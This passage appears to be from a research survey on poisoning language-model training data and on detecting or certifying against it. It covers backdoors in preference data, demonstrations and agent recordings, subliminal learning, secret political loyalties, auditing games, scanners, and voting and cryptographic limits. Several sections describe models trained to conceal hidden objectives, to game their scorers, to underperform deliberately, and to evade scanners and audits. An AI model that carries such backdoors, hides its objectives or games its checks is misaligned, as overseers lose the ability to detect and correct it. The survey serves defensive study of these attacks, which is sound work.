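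Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested whether poisoned preference data could make a model speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up, even if nobody had asked for an opinion. They trained two models with DPO on preference pairs, 10% of which were poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer took a negative view of AI and the rejected one gave similar information without that view. On new prompts about AI, negative answers rose from 1% to 30% in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but only from 1% to 7% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

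The models had nevertheless learned the poisoned preferences. After training, Pythia assigned a higher probability to the negative answer in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs and Qwen in 99.6%. The attack on Qwen therefore succeeded almost completely by this measure, though hardly at all by another. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's loss explains the discrepancy, because it rewards the model only for making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a hundred times less likely, the loss falls, even though the model is now less likely to write the answer that the attacker wanted.

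Planting a prejudice through demonstrations took much less data. Abbas and colleagues wrote prompts in African American Vernacular English, paired them with toxic answers that repeated racial stereotypes, and mixed the pairs into an ordinary set of example answers. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on this data. In the smaller model, poisoning 1% of the examples (about 40 of roughly 4,000) markedly raised the toxicity of answers to prompts in that dialect. Toxicity changed little when the same prompts were in Standard American English. The poisoning affected the larger model more.

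Abbas and colleagues treat the dialect as a trigger, which is technically correct because the behaviour depends on a signal in the input. But an attacker does not have to insert the signal, because millions of people already write in the dialect. The model generally treats those users differently, and a tester who writes only in standard English would see almost none of this difference.

These results don't settle what share of the examples an attacker must poison to change a value that applies to everyone. Baines and colleagues' dispatcher experiment suggests that about 2% can be enough when the other examples are neutral, while the DPO result suggests that 10% can be far too few. The two experiments used different models, training methods and measures, and nobody has yet run them side by side.

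### Experiments that planted triggers in demonstrations

Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments on demonstrations, using three tasks and models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. In one task, a change in the format of multiple-choice questions made the model pick the first option. In another, any text about AI made it report negative sentiment. In the third, it refused harmless questions about preventing self-harm or drug overdoses. The poisoned share of the training data was between 2% and 10%. In all 30 configurations, each run once, the planted behaviour appeared on 82% to 100% of new test prompts.

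Their attacker publishes data. The poisoned datasets raised the models' scores on the developer's target benchmark, which gives the developer a reason to use them. On a benchmark that the attacker had not touched, one model's score for answering harmless but sensitive questions rose from 53% to 90%. The gain came from the good examples in the dataset, not the poisoned ones, and it shrank as the poisoned share grew.

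The same experiments also show that the number of poisoned examples alone can be a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. In the sentiment task, 100 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000 produced a success rate of at least 99%. When the attacker instead poisoned a benchmark's test questions and the developer trained on copies or paraphrases of them, 200 poisoned examples produced a success rate below 8%. Those 200 came from only 50 originals, and Wu and colleagues think this narrower range of content may have kept the model from generalizing to new texts.

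Many developers have another model rewrite their training examples, and this removes some triggers. When three commercial models paraphrased poisoned questions, triggers made of rare character strings disappeared completely. A topic used as a trigger survived in more than 99% of cases, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic, and the trigger still worked after training on the rewritten examples.

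Attackers can also poison the recordings of earlier runs that developers often use to train agents. Research listed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, found that altering 5% of such recordings was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information when a tool or web page displayed a trigger.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026), a study by Northeastern University and Microsoft, reported a much higher dose for coding agents. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on recordings of about 2,400 solved programming tasks. They added poisoned recordings, equal to 25% or 50% of the original number, in which the agent ran a harmful command after meeting the trigger. They also added an unpoisoned twin of each poisoned recording to teach the model to act only on the trigger, so the poison made up about a sixth or a quarter of the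 final training set.

The attack succeeded at least 86% of the time at either dose on tasks like those in training. On five real software projects that the models had not seen, it succeeded 33% to 63% of the time at the lower dose and 84% to 95% of the time at the higher one. Testing only on familiar tasks would have suggested that the lower dose was enough.

The poisoned recordings were also easy to spot by reading them, because they included reasoning in which the agent openly acknowledged the trigger. When Syros and colleagues left that reasoning out, success on the unseen projects fell to 1% or less. They concede that larger models might learn the behaviour without it.

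Fine-tuning on the poisoned set made the agents worse at ordinary programming, so Syros and colleagues then gave them a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The smaller model recovered and beat its clean original on one of two benchmarks, while the larger one recovered less. The backdoor remained, with a success rate of 96% in the smaller model and 84% in the larger. Syros and colleagues conclude that further training on good behaviour is not an effective defence. That is probably right for training in which the trigger never appears, but they tested only 12 steps of reinforcement learning on one model and 22 on the other, far less than a commercial developer would apply.

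They could also tie the backdoor to one coding program. The harmful command never appeared when they ran the triggered model in a different program, so an auditor would have to test the model in the same software the victim uses.

The attacker in *Kerkoporta* controls both the data and the training, and publishes the finished model for others to download. Its success rates therefore reflect the danger of downloading a stranger's model more than what one contributor could do to a developer's dataset. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog from the same month, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model can lead to an attacker running code on a user's machine.

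### Why the reported doses differ

The studies report attacks that succeeded after poisoning as little as about 1% of the data and others that took a quarter of it. Much of this variation comes from differences in what each group measured and what it let the attacker do.

| Study | Poisoned data | Where the researchers measured the effect | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
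| Shi and colleagues | The most safety-relevant labels | Scores of a reward model | Inspect all pairs and flip any label |
| Wu and colleagues, preferences | 10% of pairs | Answers to new prompts | Supply preference pairs |
| Abbas and colleagues | 1% of examples | Toxicity of answers in one dialect | Add example answers |
| Wu and colleagues, demonstrations | 2% to 10% of examples | Answers to new prompts | Publish a dataset or benchmark |
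| Syros and colleagues | About 17% to 25% of recordings | Commands executed in unfamiliar projects | Control the data and the training |

The effect of poisoning is easiest to find in the reward model, because corrupted scores do not always lead to corrupted behaviour. The formula for the second stage implies that a language model trained hard on the scores will still choose the better answer nearly every time if flipped labels shrink the gap between two scores without reversing it. A backdoor is less likely to lose its effect this way, because it can reverse the gap on triggered prompts while leaving it normal elsewhere.

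The choice of examples matters just as much. In a dataset of 100,000 preference pairs, 2,000 might bear on a particular value. An attacker who can identify those pairs can corrupt a majority of them by flipping 1,001 labels, about 1% of the dataset. An attacker flipping labels at random would have to flip more than half of the dataset. Bhatia and colleagues found hardly any difference in values between the two answers in standard preference pairs, so the number of relevant pairs could easily be below 2,000. The percentage of the whole dataset that is poisoned is therefore a poor measure of safety. An auditor needs to know how many clean examples bear on the value in question, and who supplied them.

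### Harder to reach, less diluted

Few people could choose examples as freely as Shi and colleagues did, because ranking the pairs requires the full dataset and a reward model trained on it. An insider or a successful intruder might have both, but a single rater sees only the pairs they are assigned. Tice and colleagues used 270,000 items of preference data for their research model, so a rater who judged 50 pairs a day and flipped every one would need 54 working days to corrupt 1% of them. A rater assigned to a small, specialised batch could corrupt most of it much sooner.

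Outsiders can poison the data more easily when developers download public datasets, which is the scenario in the benchmark attack. An attacker who publishes such a dataset can choose every example in it, although the developer still decides whether to use it and what to mix it with.

Once in the training set, poisoned post-training data face fewer obstacles than poisoned web pages. The model trains on them near the end, when little training remains to overwrite them, and they are already in the form the assistant will use to answer users. Flipped preference labels are also very hard to detect by reading the data. Both answers are genuine, and because honest raters often disagree, a false label looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.

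## Detection experiments: finding manipulation in the data or in the trained model

An inspector can look for manipulation in the training data or in the finished model. The simplest way to inspect data is to read a random sample. If k of N documents are poisoned, someone who reads n of them finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − k/N)^n

If 250 of the 260 million documents in a training set are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one. (The largest training set in the 250-document experiment would have about 260 million documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each.) For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 3.1 million documents, which at a minute each would take 26 years of full-time work.

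Post-training datasets are small enough to check by sampling. If 1% of the example answers in a dataset are poisoned, reading 300 at random gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned answer. The reader still has to recognise it, and a flipped preference label is harder to spot than gibberish. A reader who recognises only one poisoned example in ten has to read ten times as many to have the same chance of catching one.

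### Filters and their two kinds of error

Automatic filters can scan all the data, but they miss some poison and remove some clean text. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the first error with a filter that catches 99.9% of the poison, assuming that an attack needs 287,000 poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues put the count at 420,000. To get that many past the filter, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as many, or 420 million, which is still only 0.00042% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. If the filter catches 99%, the attacker has to plant only 42 million.

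The example also assumes that the filter never removes clean text, which Banerjee and Aarne concede is unrealistic. If the filter wrongly removed 1% of the clean text, the developer would lose a trillion clean tokens to remove 420 million poisoned ones, or about 2,400 for every poisoned token. Nobody could check that much discarded text by hand, and losing the clean text would make the model worse.

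Developers can measure how much a filter misses by adding known malicious samples to the data and counting how many get through. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this mainly to detect whether someone has replaced or weakened the filter. The measured miss rate applies only to malicious data that resembles the samples.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tried using a language model to read the training data. They gave Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters a secret loyalty. When a user held extreme views that would benefit a particular politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, for example through political violence. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated 100 random conversations from each training set on a five-point scale of concern. With 12.5% of the data poisoned, it gave seven conversations the top rating, and five of those were poisoned.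 With 3.125% poisoned, it gave three the top rating, and one of those was poisoned.

A hundred conversations should contain about twelve poisoned ones in the first case and three in the second, so probably fewer than half of them got the top rating. Lamerton and Roger point out that finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. But at each of the three poison levels they tried, two ordinary conversations also got the top rating, or about 2% of the clean ones. At that rate, investigators could work through the 200 false alarms in a dataset of 10,000 conversations, but they would face about five million in a corpus of 260 million documents.

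### Data that look innocent

The poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence, which made the monitor's task easier. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025, a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text has nothing to do with the trait, so a reader would see no such warning sign.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They delete any output that refers to the trait. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences and ask it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is. The student sometimes answers that it loves cats, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

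The effect is most reliable when teacher and student share a base model. When a Qwen model was trained on GPT-4o's output, for example, almost nothing carried over. But traits can pass between unrelated models when the teacher's text covers a broad range of subjects, and some students learn nothing even from a copy of themselves. Banerjee and Aarne therefore go too far in treating the shared base as a strict condition, though their advice that developers be especially careful with data written by the model they are training is sensible.

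Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. But in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) got a stronger effect without LoRA by training only the table that turns tokens into numbers. The trait then appeared even in Llama models that had barely responded to the standard recipe. So LoRA can't be the whole explanation, and a developer can't assume that a different training method would be safe.

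Hu, Koyejo and Potts also showed that the hidden trait can be recovered from the data before anyone trains on them. Suppose a model wrote the data under a secret instruction s\*. Give the same model some other instruction s and measure how badly it predicts the data. On average,

loss(s) = H + D(s\*, s)

H is the randomness in the teacher's writing, which no instruction can remove. D measures how far the model's behaviour under s differs from its behaviour under s\*. D is never negative, and under mild conditions it is zero only when the two instructions are the same. The instruction that best predicts the data is therefore the one that produced it.

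There are too many possible instructions to try them all, so the SALVE method searches for a good one in two steps. It first adjusts a block of numbers that stands in for an instruction until the model predicts the data well. It then asks the model to put that block into words, sentence by sentence, and keeps the sentences that predict the data best. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the recovered instruction named the right animal. GPT-5.4-mini proposed instructions after seeing examples from the data and the scores of its earlier attempts, but never named the right animal in 20 runs.

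SALVE also worked when the researchers diluted the data with unrelated numbers. It began to identify the animal at about the same concentration at which training began to change the student, as an inspector would want. It was much less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its internal activity instead of instructing it.

The test on preference data is more worrying for developers. The researchers chose 25,000 real pairs out of 740,000, favouring those that agreed with a hidden instruction to be sycophantic or malicious. They wrote no new pairs and changed no labels, and the chosen pairs looked unrelated to the instruction. Training on them still moved five models towards the trait. For almost every model, at least one of three SALVE runs produced an instruction that revealed the trait, while randomly chosen pairs nearly always produced bland instructions. Some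 of the recovered text was garbled (one instruction to flatter people also mentioned carbohydrates), so someone still has to interpret it.

Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning. One now exists, but Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested it only on models with up to about 8 billion parameters and on datasets with one planted trait. A recovered instruction is unusually direct evidence of intent because it approximates what the maker of the data asked for, though it can't show who the maker was. Honest synthetic data are also generated from instructions, so only the content of a recovered instruction can indicate wrongdoing.

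Inductive backdoors, which Betley and colleagues reported in December 2025, are even harder to find by reading the training data. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a model can learn both a trigger and its associated behaviour by generalising, so neither has to appear in the data. A search for the trigger would then find nothing. Each example can also be harmless by itself, so a filter that judges documents one at a time would have nothing to flag. Hu, Koyejo and Potts did not test SALVE on such data.

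*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 data-level defences against a planted favourable attitude. The attitude survived all of them, including some that assumed the defender knew exactly what to look for. The paper recommends adding provenance records and audits of the trained model.

### Auditing the trained model

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and they had trained it to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective. Lamerton and Roger report that questioning the model directly never worked under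 realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders, the tool Shi and colleagues used to rank preference pairs, could recover the objective. In a later game, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

Human teams are scarce and can play a given game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. Several are dispositions a manipulator might want, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

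The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped less, and some made the investigator perform worse because it followed false leads.

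How the behaviour got into the model mattered more than the choice of tool. The best tool exposed more than 80% of the models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Other models had learned it from example conversations and were then trained not to confess it, using the stronger of two methods. On those, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. This harder case is the relevant one for data contractors, because they mostly supply example conversations.

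These rates may be too low for current practice, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and a stronger investigator might do better. But the test was also easier than a real audit, because the investigator knew that every model had something to find and had ten guesses. The benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would flag a model that had nothing to find.

Lamerton and Roger's audits were less successful. They used five questioning techniques and collected 30 answers for each. None of the techniques found the secret loyalty when the auditor knew only that the model might have one, or when the auditor was told which situations activated it. When the auditor was told which politician the model was loyal to, the detection rate was between 0% and 17%, depending on the technique and the model. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations designed to bring it out.

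An auditor who doesn't know whom a model may have been trained to favor could test every plausible beneficiary in every plausible situation. Testing 100 beneficiaries in 100 situations, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 200,000 conversations. The auditor would still need to compare the answers with a clean model's. In one test where the auditor knew both the politician and the situation, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time before any loyalty training.

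In the same study, a monitor that read 100 conversations from the training data flagged poisoned ones at every poison level, while questioning the finished models revealed nothing unless the auditor already knew whom they favoured. The advantage of seeing the data would shrink or disappear if the attacker used data that look innocent.

### Scanning for backdoors

Scanners look for a trigger in the model's parameters or outputs, without needing to know the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that relies on three patterns. A backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned examples and will repeat parts of them when given only the markers that open a conversation. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less varied. Fragments of the trigger often work as well as the whole. The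 scanner collects memorised text, cuts it into short strings and ranks them by how closely their effects resemble a trigger's.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still pass such a test about one time in twenty. The 88% figure applies only to backdoors that always produce the same output. When the planted behaviour was to write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

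A backdoor with a looser trigger leaked much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation premise on a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. The most successful method, also the crudest, added each of about 24,000 tokens in turn to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack,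 and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. Trying every pair of tokens from that list would mean testing 576 million candidates and generating 86 billion answers, and many triggers are longer than two tokens. More efficient searches, which use the model's gradients, never found the planted trigger, only all-purpose strings that break a model's safeguards whether or not anyone has poisoned it. In one model, 97% of random tokens produced the bad behaviour, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative.

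Hughes and colleagues also planted a behaviour closer to a value. They trained some models to speak negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up, with no inserted trigger. They call this the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because an auditor who doesn't already suspect that person is the target has no reason to ask about them. On a standard test of truthfulness, these models scored up to 10% differently from an otherwise identical model trained without the poison, but the auditor in their scenario would not have such a model for comparison.

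Knowing how a scanner works helps an attacker evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a scanner that reads a model's parameters without running the model. On two small models, it named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Against an attacker who had adapted to it, it succeeded in 0 of 16, and the backdoor still worked in all eight models where the attacker used the simplest evasion. Most of the other detection rates come from attackers who were not trying to evade the scanner being tested. Better scanners may not solve this completely, since there is a theorem that some backdoors are undetectable.

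### Tracing behaviour to its source

When an audit turns up something strange, data attribution methods try to find the training data responsible. The classic method, the influence function, estimates how a particular answer would have changed if one training example had counted slightly more, without retraining the model. According to *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this takes a great deal of computation for large models. The estimates also become unstable when training passes through several stages with different data and goals, as it does for every commercial assistant.

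Mo and colleagues instead train the model to output its sources. They tag each dataset and train the model on every example twice, once normally and once with a special debugging token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer later adds the token to a prompt, the model outputs an answer followed by a dataset tag. The token works like a backdoor trigger, except that the developer planted it.

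The test used two 8-billion-parameter models, trained on five datasets over two stages. On new questions, the models' built-in tags identified the right dataset about 96% of the time. A small classifier that read only the finished answers did slightly better, at about 98%, which suggests that the datasets were easy to tell apart. One was medical, for example, and another concerned fictitious authors. The built-in tags did better than the external methods when answers were single letters, which gave those methods almost no information to use.

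It is easier to recognise that an answer about medicine came from the medical dataset than to explain a political slant. The experiment did not test a planted disposition, so it's unknown whether the tags would identify a contractor's file that had shifted a model's views on many subjects. Developers can't add the tags to a finished model, and Mo and colleagues warn that someone could train a model to name the wrong source. They also leave open whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources, which is roughly what web data contains.

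Banerjee and Aarne suggest starting from a specific suspected behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and searching the data for examples that could have taught it. They list this as an open problem but consider it easier than finding all poisoned data, because the number of truly dangerous behaviours may be small.

### Combining inspection with provenance

Provenance records reduce the reading needed when they let an inspector narrow the search to particular sources. Suppose the 260 million documents came from 2,600 sources of equal size, and one source supplied all 250 poisoned ones. An inspector who suspected that source would need to read about 1,200 of its documents for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. An inspector with no suspect would have to read 1,200 documents from every source, again about 3.1 million in total. The inspector therefore needs a reason to suspect a source,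 for example an audit that found a slant on a subject that few sources cover.

Some inspections depend on records. SALVE recovers a hidden instruction most directly when it uses the model that wrote the data, so the developer has to know which model that was. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the model for every synthetic example. They also recommend logging every filter and transformation, which would help with the selected preference pairs. Each of those pairs was genuine and would pass hash and signature checks, because the manipulation was only in which pairs were chosen. A log kept honestly would show that someone had cut 740,000 pairs to 25,000 and what rule they had used.

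Inspection can provide evidence about intent, which hashes and signatures can't. The contractor's misleading answers on immigration would pass every check of identity and origin, but a careful reader or a recovered instruction might expose them. Inspecting files can't show that the data is complete, but an audit of the finished model covers everything that went into it, including data that nobody disclosed.

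Passing an audit is weak evidence that a model wasn't manipulated, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has manipulated a model, and an audit catches 58% of manipulations and never flags an unmanipulated model. If the model passes, the chance of manipulation falls only to about 4.5%. At the 22% detection rate for the hardest models in AuditBench, it falls to 8%.

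## Mathematical results: limits on poisoning and on detecting it

A detection experiment measures how a method performed against the attacks tested, while a theorem covers every attack that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of. The theorem's value therefore depends on how well those assumptions fit real language models.

### Outvoting the poison

A certified defence guarantees that a model's answer to a particular input would stay the same if an attacker changed up to a certain number of training examples. The defence doesn't need to identify the poisoned examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each slice and uses their most common answer. A hash of each example determines its slice, so adding or deleting an example changes only one slice.

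Suppose 100 models classify an image, and 70 vote "cat" while 30 vote "dog". The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it. Each vote that moves from "cat" to "dog" narrows the gap by two. After 19 poisoned examples the vote is 51 to 49, and a twentieth makes it a tie. The answer therefore withstands 19 poisoned examples, or 20 if ties go to "cat". In general, with n₁ votes for the leading answer and n₂ for the runner-up, it withstands

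r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 0 if a tie goes to the leading answer and 1 if it doesn't. Altering an existing example amounts to deleting one and inserting another, possibly in two different slices, so the vote withstands only half as many alterations. Even a unanimous vote can't withstand more poisoned examples than half the number of models.

The guarantee also covers poison already in the data. If the training set contains 19 planted examples, the models' joint answer is the same as it would have been without those examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this includes backdoors, provided the trigger would have no effect on models trained on clean data. The developer still has to know from some other source that the number of planted examples is below the limit.

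This defense reduces accuracy because each model sees so little data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, Levine and Feizi used 50 models to certify half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions, and the vote was right 70% of the time. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee for half of the images covered only five changes. They did much better when the attacker could change only labels, since every model could then learn from all the images and only the labels had to be divided among them. In that setting, 1,000 models withstood 392 flipped labels with 89% accuracy. This is encouraging for preference data, where a dishonest rater can flip labels but usually can't rewrite the answers.

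Voting may be close to the best possible method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate poison only in proportion to N/n, and that voting comes within a constant factor of that limit. More clean data therefore gives a voting system more protection, because it allows more slices of a useful size, but it gave no added protection to the single models that Souly and colleagues trained.

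### Voting on text

Text is harder to certify than a label because changing one word alters the context for all the later ones, and two harmless answers may share hardly any words. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore defines two guarantees. Stability means that an attacker can't change the output at all, and validity means that they can't produce one specified harmful output. Validity is easier to guarantee. For example, if 70 models vote for one harmless word and 30 for another, an attacker can change the winner by controlling about 20 models, but needs at least 35 to make a harmful word with no votes tie for first.

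They tested this on preference data with three small models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, dividing a public Anthropic dataset among 20 copies of each. They report that an attacker with nine poisoned examples could not force the first token of a given harmful answer on 93% to 99% of prompts. That figure comes from a collective calculation, in which the attacker must spread one budget over 100 prompts. When the attacker can concentrate on a single prompt, the certified share is only 26% to 55%.

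The gap between those figures is suspicious, because the collective calculation for stability improved the result at nine poisoned examples by less than one percentage point. The published formula for validity also appears to have a condition reversed, so that the attacker can gain votes only from models that already favour the harmful word. This may be a misprint, but the figures above 90% need checking before anyone relies on them.

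Twenty models can never certify resistance to more than ten poisoned examples, far short of the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in pretraining. Certifying resistance to 250 takes at least 500 models. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 models, each on a separate 100 of 50,000 examples of an assistant calling software tools. For the median test case, an attacker would need to poison at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning, but took 150 seconds per answer on one graphics processor instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel removes the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation.

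This guarantee comes within one example of 250, but it covers only fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model would be in every voter. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would require pretraining 500 separate models. If Souly and colleagues had divided their largest training set this way, each slice would have had 520 million tokens, enough, at their usual ratio of tokens to parameters, for a model of about 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. A corpus of 100 trillion tokens would support 500 models of about 10 billion parameters each, which would be useful but much weaker than one model trained on the whole corpus.

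In practice, voting probably protects better than the certificates guarantee, because one poisoned document is rarely enough to corrupt a model. In the pretraining experiments, even 100 were not enough. Ghitu and Wicker ran PoisonBench attacks that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covers, and voting reduced the attacks' success in all 24 comparisons. In one comparison, the attack aimed to make the model bring up Donald Trump. A single model did so 47% of the time, and voting reduced this to 2%.

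However, this defence is poorly suited to a general shift in values. Each certificate covers a particular word or phrase in reply to a particular prompt, but a political slant can be worded in countless ways. A contractor who slanted a tenth of the example answers would also poison nearly every slice, so the voters would share the slant.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves in two ways that some backdoors are undetectable. The first works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures. The person training the model adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get the normal answer. Anyone with the secret key can change an input slightly so that it passes, and the component then determines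 the answer. A tester who can only query the model won't find the backdoor, because finding an input that triggers it would require forging a signature. An inspector who reads the model's parameters might still notice the added component, which is not hidden.

The second result holds even against an inspector who has the parameters, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is drawn at random and never trained. The trainer draws these weights from a rigged distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. In one version, adding the secret to any input flips the sign of every feature the network computes, which reverses the input's classification. The proof shows that any efficient test for telling rigged weights from ordinary random ones could also be used to solve a problem about lattices (regular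 grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is intractable.

In this second construction, the trainer uses the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Complete records of the training data would therefore not expose the backdoor, and a cryptographic proof of training would have to cover the random numbers as well. The theorem applies to developers and insiders who control the training run. It does not show that a data contractor or someone who plants web pages could do the same. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that data poisoning would probably not produce undetectable backdoors.

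Language models also differ greatly from these networks. Their developers train every layer, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs weights from a known random distribution, which trained weights don't have. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the idea to deep networks. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, and even an inspector with unlimited computing power can't detect it. However, the first layer still has to be random and frozen, and the trainer again plants the backdoor. They also report that one of the 2022 backdoors is weak, because outsiders without the key can manipulate the model at least as effectively as its owner can. Work by Kalavasis and colleagues does apply to language models, using a technique that scrambles a program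 so thoroughly that nobody can read it. Bogdanov and colleagues call this far from practical and note that even the honest models would need to contain scrambled circuits.

### An attacker who controls only the data

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved something close to the opposite for data poisoning. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. If the model learns the rule in training, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and recover it. If no efficient method can learn the rule, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

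Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to recover.

The weak point of this result in practice is that each of the defender's examples must be marked as a trigger or not, and a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no triggers to mark. Kaneko says that recovering the rule is a different task from discovering that a backdoor exists. The theorem is therefore more useful for an investigation after an incident than for a first audit. It also doesn't cover attackers who use their secret to craft the training inputs themselves, as someone who writes poisoned documents might.

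### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes cleaning a model without first checking it for tampering, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. The method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock, but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, runs the program to get x + u and y − u, and then runs it again to add the two results. Each of the three runs fails at most 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely for any x and y.

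For a model, the trick is to replace an input that an attacker may have chosen with random inputs, on which a backdoored model is nearly always right. This works only if the correct answers follow a pattern that lets the defender work out one answer from others. The 2024 paper proves that the method works for answers close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical functions, including shallow decision trees, and describes its results as preliminary evidence. Nobody knows such a pattern for good answers to questions about immigration. The method also assumes that the model is right on most inputs, so it does not protect against a general shift, which affects the answers to the random inputs too.

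A defender can also check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game in which the attacker must make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender sees the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power can use the model's answers to other inputs to work out what its answer to this one should be, then check for a mismatch. This works reliably only if the backdoor changes the model's answers on a share of inputs much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of the given type can label in every possible way. For networks with billions of parameters, d is probably in the billions or more, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. With realistic computing power,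 the defender can still win for decision trees, but not for general circuits if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. It is an open question whether a trained language model more closely resembles a decision tree or a general circuit.

### Does the required poison grow with the data?

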